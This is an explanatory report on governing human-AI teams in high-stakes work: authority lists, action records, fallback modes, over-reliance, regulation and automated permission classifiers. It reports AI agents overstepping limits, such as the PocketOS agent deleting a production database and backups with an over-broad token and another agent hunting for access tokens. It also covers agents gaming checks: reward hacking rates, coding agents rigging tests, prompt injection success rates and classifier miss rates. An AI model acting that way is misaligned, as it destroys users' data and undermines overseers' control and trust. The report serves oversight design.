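# Human-AI teams in high-stakes work: limits on what the AI may do, records of its actions, fallback modes and training against over-reliance

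## What governance-by-design means, and the terms used

Governance-by-design is the practice of building the rules for a human-AI team into its equipment and routines before the team starts work. Writing the rules as problems turn up is a poor plan in aviation, medicine, shipping or defence. The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to coordinate to finish a task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers terms like "supertools" because "teammate" may mislead users about what they are dealing with. The report keeps the word "team" but rejects the idea that it gives people and machines equal authority.

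Proposals for human-AI teams in high-stakes work usually include four measures. An authority list is a written list of the actions an AI may take alone, those that need a person's confirmation, and those it may never take. An action record, or audit trail, is a stored, protected account of what the team did, on whose authority and on what information. A fallback mode is the defined way of working when the AI is unavailable, unsure or wrong. Crew training is meant to prevent over-reliance, which means depending on automation more than its reliability justifies.

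A hospital IT department might use an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can run commands as well as write text) to free up storage. One afternoon the agent finds a database named like an old test copy and prepares a command to delete it. The database holds the current medication records of two wards. A technician sees an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse an action before it runs. The technician has allowed about thirty actions since lunch, all of them harmless.

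An authority list that forbade the agent to delete any database would have prevented the harm, provided that something enforced it. This could be an automated check, which is a separate program or model that allows or blocks an AI's action before it runs. If the list only required confirmation, preventing the deletion would depend on the technician checking the request before approving it, which is what training tries to ensure. A fallback mode would not save the database, but nurses with printed charts and a backup on separate storage might get through the evening without giving anyone a wrong dose. The action record would come too late to prevent the harm, but it would show who allowed the deletion and what the screen showed them, which might make another such deletion less likely.

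Something similar happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a small American company that makes booking software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. The agent had run into a credentials problem during a routine task and, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, used an access token with far broader permissions than its purpose required. No approval prompt appeared. PocketOS had written safety rules into the agent's configuration, which amounted to a kind of authority list, but nothing enforced them. The backups were on the same storage volume as the data, so the newest copy left to fall back on was three months old. The company's founder, Jer Crane, later posted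 that Railway had recovered the more recent data, as Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports, but Techzine describes the recovery as incomplete.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the model generated a list of the rules it had broken. Headlines called this text a "confession", but it can't replace a record that the system stores during the action. For agents that run computer networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) lists the minimum to record: the version of the policy in force, the evidence the agent retrieved and its source, every tool call with its inputs and outputs, the changes proposed and the changes made, and the results of the checks that allowed the action. The record also needs protection against tampering so that people can rely on it after an incident.

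### Who does what

An early forerunner of the authority list appeared in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control. A group of researchers under the psychologist Paul Fitts asked how to divide responsibility between people and machines, and answered with eleven statements. They judged that people were better at detecting small amounts of light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines, they thought, were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, performing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

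Fitts's group conceded that they could not foresee what engineers would build, and several entries on their list have since moved from one column to the other. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, still defend the list as an approximation that captures the main regularity of automation, which is that it makes sense to automate a function when the machine does it better. Critics they discuss, including Sidney Dekker and David Woods, reply that a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody anticipated, rather than simply replacing a human weakness. The hospital case supports the critics here. The agent is better than the technician at going through ten thousand files, but giving it that work has turned the technician into someone who answers prompts.

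Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) shifted attention from who does a task to how a decision passes between person and machine. Their scale has ten levels. At the bottom, the person does everything. A little higher, the computer offers options, then recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes in time, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 10 it decides everything and leaves the person out. The step from level 5 to level 6 makes a large practical difference because the computer can then act while the person is away.

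A single number describes most systems badly, however. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The storage agent might list every database and its size without help (gathering) and estimate which ones nobody uses (analysing), but leave the technician to pick the ones to delete (deciding) and type the command (acting). It might also do all four itself. The National Academies committee calls it inaccurate to read the levels as implying a contest between human and AI control, as readers often have.

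In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) present a similar, newer scale for AI agents, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a developer can set the same very capable agent at any of the five levels. The table shows the storage agent at three of them, each with the nearest level on the 1978 scale.

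| Technician's role | What the agent does | What the technician can do | Nearest 1978 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests databases that look unused, when asked | Chooses and deletes, or ignores the suggestion | 3 or 4 |
| Approver | Runs the clean-up alone, but stops before each deletion | Allows or refuses | 5 |
| Observer | Deletes whatever it judges unused, and logs it | Reads the log, or shuts the whole agent down | 7 |

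An authority list has to cover what the agent can reach as well as when it must ask. Feng and colleagues separate an agent's autonomy, or how much it may do without asking, from what they call its agency, which depends on its tools. An agent that can use only a calculator could do little damage even if it ran all night without supervision. The failure at PocketOS came largely from the agent's tools, since the token gave it a power to delete that its task did not need.

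Law and policy often use a coarser vocabulary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions. A person in the loop approves every decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets the goals and checks the overall results afterwards. In the hospital, a technician in the loop answers a prompt for every deletion. A technician on the loop watches a queue of pending deletions, with a ten-minute delay and a stop button. A manager over the loop tells the agent to keep storage below 80 per cent full, reads a weekly report, and can learn of a bad deletion only from the action record. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale (*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), so many organisations will presumably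 mix these arrangements.

A person can be part of a system without controlling it. A NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies committee cites, listed five requirements for meaningful control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. The technician's two buttons meet the first two requirements. Whether the other three are met depends on the afternoon's workload and on what the prompt shows. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described operators in supervisory jobs as having very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. In the same year, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the skill people need at takeover, which is the moment and process by which a person resumes a task the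 automation was doing.

### Ways of relying too much

Over-reliance can affect both how people monitor a machine and how they use its advice. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too rarely or too shallowly, so that people miss its failures or notice them late. For example, a technician who has seen a green light beside the nightly backup for a year might stop opening the log and not notice that the backups have been empty for three weeks. Automation bias means using a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself, as when a pharmacist accepts the dose that the software proposes without checking the patient's kidney results.

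Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that definitions of complacency generally agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm, and performs worse as a result. They also report an objection to the third element, that a definition requiring a failure assumes its own outcome. Some researchers instead compare the person's rate of checking with an optimal rate. By that standard, a technician who checks backups too rarely could be complacent even in a year when every backup works. But the optimal rate may be low for someone who has five other jobs and monitors a machine that almost never fails.

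Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, as when a nurse overlooks a patient's falling oxygen level because no alarm sounded. Merritt and colleagues use the term slightly differently, counting a failure to act on an accurate signal as an omission. A commission error is following wrong automated advice despite available contrary evidence. The technician would commit one by allowing the deletion because the agent had labelled the database "unused", when the same screen showed that a ward had written to it four minutes earlier. Researchers long studied complacency and bias separately, but the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as overlapping, with attention central to both.

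Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with answering many approval prompts. An organisation can check for it by measuring the catch rate, which is the share of harmful or wrong actions that a human or automated reviewer stops. Real disasters are too rare to give a useful figure, so testers can use planted errors, which are known, harmless errors inserted into the work to see whether reviewers notice them. If the hospital plants ten bad deletion requests and the technician refuses seven, the catch rate is 70 per cent. A second measure is also needed, because a technician who refused every request would score 100 per cent but free no storage.

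### Which actions are consequential

A consequential action is one that would cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm if it were wrong. Someone has to decide which actions are consequential before any list, prompt or record can single them out. That decision depends on how severe and how reversible the harm would be, who would bear it, and how much time there is.

Severity is the easiest factor to handle in advance. IMDA says even a largely independent agent should stop for approval at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a preset amount. An agent that can only read data is also less dangerous than one that can write it, although read access is enough to leak patient records.

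Reversibility is harder to judge, because it depends on the setup around a command. Deleting a database is catastrophic unless a tested copy is stored elsewhere. Crane did not know that Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data. If an approval prompt had appeared at PocketOS, a careful reviewer might well have allowed the deletion, believing it could be undone.

The person at the screen is often not the one a mistake would harm. The patients on the two wards cannot see the prompt or object, and they would suffer from a mistake that leads only to an unpleasant meeting for the technician. Harm to outsiders is a reason to put an action in a stricter part of the list than its effect on the organisation would suggest.

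Whether the machine should wait for a person's confirmation depends partly on how much time there is. Deleting an unused database can safely wait until tomorrow, so there is time to ask. An aircraft that must avoid a collision has seconds, and waiting for an answer could be a worse mistake than acting without one. The National Academies committee mentions space hardware that puts itself into a "safe mode" when it detects certain conditions. Some consequential actions therefore belong among those the machine may take alone.

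It also matters who applies these criteria, and when. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may have trouble identifying them. In the hospital, an agent that mistakes live records for a test copy will also rate their deletion as minor, and so will not ask. This is a good argument for listing the types of action that need approval (delete, pay, send, change a dose) instead of relying on the agent's own estimate of the stakes.

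### Where the views divide

Advocates of human confirmation want a person to approve each consequential action before it runs. Advocates of automated checks want a program or a second model to screen the actions and send people only the exceptions. Those who emphasise practice hold that oversight fails unless the overseers can still do the work themselves. Those who emphasise organisational responsibility want the organisation to answer for the whole arrangement, and to record every consequential action so that it can do so.

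Much of the disagreement is about facts. Do people notice when automation fails or gives wrong advice? Do they still pay attention at the hundredth approval prompt, and would an automated check catch more problems than they do? Does training or a second crew member reduce over-reliance? Can a person take over in time when the AI stops?

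## The case for human confirmation of consequential actions

The argument for having a person confirm consequential actions starts with the fact that some harm can't be undone. If an AI is about to delete two wards' medication records, waiting ten minutes for a person to confirm would do the hospital almost no harm, while losing the records could kill a patient.

As a rough rule, asking for confirmation is worthwhile when p × c × H is greater than k, where p is the chance that a proposed action is wrong, c is the share of wrong actions the checker catches, H is the harm a wrong action would do, and k is the cost of asking, including delay and good actions wrongly refused. Suppose one proposed deletion in a thousand is wrong, a wrong one costs the hospital €500,000, and the technician catches 70 per cent of them. Each prompt then saves €350 on average, for perhaps €5 of the technician's time.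 Even a technician who caught only one bad deletion in ten would save €50 per prompt, so confirmation of the gravest actions can be worthwhile even when the checker is quite inattentive. But if a wrong action costs only €5,000 and the technician catches one in ten, the prompt saves 50 cents and costs €5. Technicians will probably also catch a smaller share of errors as prompts multiply, so requiring confirmation for trivial actions weakens the protection against serious mistakes.

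A person may also know things the machine cannot access. The storage agent can read file names and dates of last use, but the technician may have heard that a ward went back to its old software this week. The best-known example is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. People remember Petrov because his judgement was correct, and one case is poor evidence of what other officers would have done in his position.

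Someone must also answer for the outcome, and nobody can discipline or sue a language model. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use of AI at every level of command. A commander can answer for a system that acts by itself, so accountability alone doesn't require confirmation. But it seems unfair, and probably useless, to blame people for an action they had no chance to stop.

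Lawmakers, defence officials and AI developers all support some form of human confirmation, though for different actions. The European Union wrote human oversight into its AI Act. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The AI developer Anthropic wants people to make the final decision to use force, and considers the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 it rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against those weapons, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In software work, Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues.

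### How to build an authority list

"Human control" is too vague to program. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, analysed 698 early discussion threads from two Reddit communities about AI agents and found that the phrase had no shared meaning. In one community, people who deployed agents mostly meant permissions, limits on execution and ways to roll back mistakes. The other community, formed around a social network for agents, cared more about trust and legitimacy. An authority list defines control in the deployers' sense, action by action.

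The team should first list every operation that the agent's tools and access tokens permit. These often allow much more than the agent's task requires. At PocketOS, the list would have included deleting the production database.

The inventory also has to list deciding and acting separately, because people tend to conflate them. On 6 July 2026, for example, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, operators directed the drone to the station and its software then chose what to hit, probably the propane tanks. If the inventory had a single entry for "strike", the operators' part might count as confirmation, although no person picked the target.

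Next, the team rates each action's severity and reversibility, assuming the worst plausible mistake rather than the usual result. Deleting the right database harms nobody, so the rating should assume that the wrong one is deleted. To rate reversibility, someone has to try undoing the action. The team should treat deletion as permanent until a technician has restored a database from separate storage and timed the restoration.

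Each action then falls into one of four categories based on its ratings. If the harm would be trivial, the agent may act alone. If it would be moderate and easy to reverse, the agent may act and report. If it would be severe or hard to reverse, the agent must ask first. If the action could be disastrous and the agent has no need to perform it, the agent may never take it. The main exception is an action too urgent to wait for an answer, which the agent may take without asking.

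The US Department of Homeland Security forbids staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of government benefits. But according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a recent revision lets the department's chief AI officer permit even prohibited uses, after consulting other officials and documenting the reasons, as long as the exception is lawful. Any list of prohibited AI uses should therefore state who can make exceptions.

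The list names who may confirm actions in the "ask first" category. That person needs the knowledge to judge the request, the authority to refuse it and the time to review it. It's a bad idea to choose someone whose deadline depends on approval.

Finally, the list sets out what happens if nobody answers. For a deletion, no reply should count as a refusal, and the request should pass to someone else after a fixed time. The Pentagon adopted a similar escalation rule in September 2026, though for approving counter-drone equipment rather than AI actions. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that each approval hurdle must have an owner, a deadline and an escalation route. If an approver has not replied within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's front office. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside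 the risk of using the equipment.

For the hospital's storage agent, a short version of the list might look like this:

| Action | Worst plausible mistake | Category | Who may confirm | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List databases and their sizes | A wrong figure in a report | Act alone | No one needed | Does not apply |
| Move a database to slower storage | Slow screens on a ward for an hour | Act and report | No one needed | Does not apply |
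| Pause a job that is about to fill the disk | A late laboratory summary | Act and report, because waiting could stop the ward systems | No one needed | Does not apply |
| Delete a database | Loss of live patient records | Ask first | Database administrator on duty, after calling the ward that owns the data | Nothing runs; the on-call manager gets the request after four hours |
| Delete or alter backups | No recovery from any other mistake | Never | Nobody | Does not apply |

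### What official texts require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in hiring, credit scoring, public administration and medicine. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, including over-reliance on the output.

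For most high-risk systems, the Act requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that a person approve each action. It goes further for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a watch list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's recitals justify this rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match. They allow both people to come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. EU or national lawmakers can lift the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to detention, if they consider two checks disproportionate.

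None of this is binding yet. The high-risk obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay leaves time to write technical standards, which could settle how strict Article 14 is in practice. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but would need a test such as planting errors to learn whether people press it when they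 should.

The US military's main text on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every strike, though people often describe it that way. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

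According to DoD ManTech, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, a requirement clarified in the directive's 2023 revision. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. So the people who exercise judgement may be those who approved the design years earlier. The directive also excludes cyber operations, mines and unarmed platforms.

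The Pentagon may be moving further from human confirmation of AI actions. NDTV reports that its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 without public announcement, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The same document warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible. In June the president ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December.

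The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies aviation AI by how much authority the person keeps. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets out three levels. At level 1 the AI supplies information (1A) or supports a decision (1B), and the person keeps full authority. At level 2 the person and the AI work as a team. At 2A the AI carries out decisions and actions under the person's direction, and the person still has full authority. At 2B it decides and acts under supervision, and the person has only partial authority. Level 3 covers advanced automation, in which the person has limited authority (3A) or none during operation (3B). The paper's detailed guidance stops at level 2. The AI in one cockpit might need several levels, because suggesting a diversion airport and tuning the radio have very different consequences.

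Singapore's voluntary 2026 framework for agentic AI comes closest to an authority list. Its publisher, IMDA, suggests approval at critical steps and checkpoints for unusual behaviour, such as an agent trying to access a system outside its normal work. The checkpoints for unusual behaviour are useful because no list of critical steps will be complete. IMDA also advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, train the approvers and audit whether their oversight still works.

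### One final authority for each action

A badly written list can give two authorities final say over the same action. This happened over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev airliner carrying a large group of schoolchildren and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. In Zurich, a single controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Part of the controller's collision warning system and the main telephone lines had been switched off for maintenance, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach Zurich by phone.

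Less than a minute before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb. TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate their instructions so that the planes move apart, and the Boeing's unit issued an instruction to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, who repeated the order to descend without knowing what either unit had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

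The German investigators' 2004 report blamed the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against the TCAS advice. It also found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, which it treated as an additional aid, whereas other guidance was that pilots should not manoeuvre against TCAS. Each crew could therefore believe it was following the rules.

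The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, tightened its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's flight path until the conflict is over.

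After the Überlingen accident, which advocates of human confirmation sometimes cite, a new rule gave TCAS advice priority over the controller's instructions. With seconds left, the controller had less information than the two TCAS units. The accident is good evidence that each action needs one final authority and that everyone involved must know who or what it is, which is a narrower principle than human confirmation. In the hospital, the list should specify in advance whether the ward's "keep" or the administrator's "delete" prevails when they disagree.

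### Instructions and enforcement

A team can put its authority list in the model's initial instructions, but compliance then depends on the model. Alternatively, the team can enforce the list through permissions and credentials, so that a forbidden action fails even if the model attempts it.

The hospital could enforce confirmation by giving the agent an access token that lets it read and move databases but not delete them. To delete a database, the agent would send a request to a separate approval service, which holds the deletion credential. The service would show the administrator the exact database and when someone last wrote to it, and would delete only that database if the administrator agreed. Because the agent never handles the deletion credential, a model that misread or ignored its instructions and tried to delete a database directly would only get an error message.

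Recent tests give some idea of how far a team can rely on instructions alone. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks that measures, among other things, reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest rate, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so in 4.1 per cent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

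These are rates of cheating on tasks, and a model might break an explicit authority list more or less often. But even the best rate would be uncomfortably high for consequential actions. If an agent had 100 opportunities to break the list in a day and took each with a probability of 0.8 per cent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach would be about 55 per cent. At 4.1 per cent, it would be over 98 per cent.

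The figures also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had an 11 per cent probability of cheating on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and was still the most honest model. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of the benchmark, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. But in a small experiment on older models, *CS2881r Week 8 When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, coding agents given an impossible sorting task often rigged the tests even when the prompt explicitly forbade it.

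Outsiders can also interfere with an agent's instructions by hiding commands in a web page or document it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers compromised the most resistant model 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, and the least resistant 94.3 per cent of the time. Nothing in the prompt can make an agent delete data with a credential that doesn't permit deletion.

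Enforcement also has gaps. An agent without permission to delete a database might still be able to shorten the data's retention period to one day, after which the storage system would delete the data automatically. The team has to look for every route to the harmful result and will probably miss some. This is a reason to give the agent few permissions instead of granting many and blocking the dangerous ones.

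Organisations can ignore written rules too. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps. But the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

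### The main objection

Credentials can force an agent to ask for permission, but they can't ensure that the administrator reviews the request before clicking "allow". A Financial Times column, republished in The Straits Times as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, argues that people struggle to keep up with the speed of AI and tend to trust machines even after a warning. It also describes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the controls takes the blame when a complex system fails. On this view, a confirmation step could do harm, because managers who believe that someone is checking may neglect the backups.

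Advocates can answer that a short list, a well-designed prompt and a second reviewer would keep reviewers attentive enough. Both sides are guessing at c, the catch rate in the earlier arithmetic. Confirmation is worth having for grave actions if reviewers catch even a tenth of the errors, but if they catch almost none, it would only delay the hospital's work and give it a person to hold responsible. Experiments on automation failures and on repeated approval prompts have measured how much reviewers catch.

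## The case for automated checks, with people handling exceptions

A coding agent can propose more actions in a morning than a person could properly review in a day. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative batch of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, an isolated area in which the agent can edit certain files but can't reach the network. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone with a request for approval, but a second AI agent reviewed them instead and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

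Answering 720 prompts at half a minute each would take a person six hours. Someone with only three questions to answer could spend ten minutes on each and still have most of the day free. Advocates of automated checks conclude that people should use their limited attention to write the rules and judge the exceptions, while a program that doesn't tire applies the rules to everything else.

People also turn off prompts that annoy them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25 per cent of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent began with permission prompts switched off. Requiring confirmation for every action may therefore protect less than a laxer rule that people leave on. Users seem willing to think about larger questions. They rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its requests to take single actions. Part of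 that gap must reflect how harmless most single actions are.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released a preview of its automated check, auto mode, in March 2026 and made it the starting mode for Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans in August. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. The configuration for US health data still started with manual approval.

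Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the fixed order in which Claude Code decides how to handle an action. Claude Code first applies any rules that people have written to allow an action, ask about it or deny it. Rules that deny an action hold in every mode. Claude Code then allows actions that only read data, and most edits to files in the project folder, which users can normally undo with version control. Everything else, including most system commands and changes to files outside the project, goes to a second model, the classifier.

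Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the same input before making the final decision. The input consists of the user's messages and the agent's actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action.

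The classifier has to judge how much harm an action could do and whether the user authorised it. By default it blocks actions that destroy data irreversibly or send it outside the organisation. It also blocks actions that weaken security (by disabling logs, for example), rely on code or credentials the agent has no reason to trust, or bypass review and affect other people's work. Anthropic designed auto mode to block the kinds of action seen in two incidents at the company. In one, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. In the other, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching for other access tokens, much as the PocketOS deletion started.

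When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and a person has to approve actions again. Auto mode restarts once the person approves the action they are asked about. Repeated blocks may mean that the agent is taking steps towards something harmful, or only that the classifier lacks information about the organisation's systems, and a person is better placed to tell which.

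That fallback needs someone to be there. For unattended sessions, Anthropic originally wrote that the process ends at the limit, but its later documentation describes the agent continuing to work without running the blocked action. A hospital that runs its storage agent overnight would want to know which happens.

### What the check gets wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real overreaching actions, which were dangerous and went beyond what the user had authorised. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the ordinary actions, or about 40, and missed 17 per cent of the overreaching ones, or about nine. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

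The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the overreaching ones. Adding the second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions. That may be a sensible trade for a programmer who would otherwise switch the checks off, but an organisation with patients to protect might prefer to accept more false alarms.

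In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that such errors can't be eliminated, because a check can only estimate a user's intention, which nobody can observe directly, even afterwards. "Even afterwards" seems a little too strong, since an angry user is fairly good evidence of a misunderstanding, but that evidence comes too late to prevent the harm. The paper sensibly advises that a check should present its verdict as an estimate with a confidence level, and never call the user's intent "verified".

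An automated check can also be wrong about what an action will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same clean-up command may delete only replaceable files in one project and the original source code in another. Their method runs each command in an isolated environment, then has a model review what changed. On 682 programming tasks, harm occurred in 6.7 per cent with this method and in at least 14.8 per cent with each of six existing systems. The method can undo only effects that stay inside the isolated environment, so it could not undo an email or a payment.

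Results also depend on how clear the user's request is. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic reported. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of overreaching actions in a synthetic test, but Trębacz and colleagues warn users not to treat it as a guarantee of security.

Even so, an imperfect check can be worthwhile because it costs so little. In the earlier example, one action in a thousand was wrong, each mistake cost €5,000, and asking an inattentive technician cost more than it saved. A check that catches 83 per cent of the mistakes saves an average of €4.15 per action, for perhaps a few cents of computing. If a mistake costs €500,000, however, the 17 per cent that the check misses still cost an average of €85 per action, which can justify paying for a person's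 review as well.

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database occurred without an explicit request in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. The automated check also did better in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

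Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they don't show how common harm is overall. If the safety systems flagged one in 100 manual sessions and one in 40 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be about equally common in both, at roughly six sessions in 10,000. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different skills or given the agent different tasks. A model did the grading, and the company that sells the product published the result. The comparison makes it less likely that auto mode is more dangerous than manual mode, but it doesn't reliably show how much safer auto mode is.

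Anthropic still advises people using auto mode to check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would surely include deleting a hospital's databases. It doesn't present auto mode as a replacement for careful review.

### Whether people write good rules

Automated checks depend on people setting the rules well, but there is little research on how well they do it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveys methods of enforcing limits on coding agents. None of the enforcement work it covers examines what happens when the rules are mistaken, contradictory or broader than their author intended.

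In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved every action and another relied on an automated reviewer. The third wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

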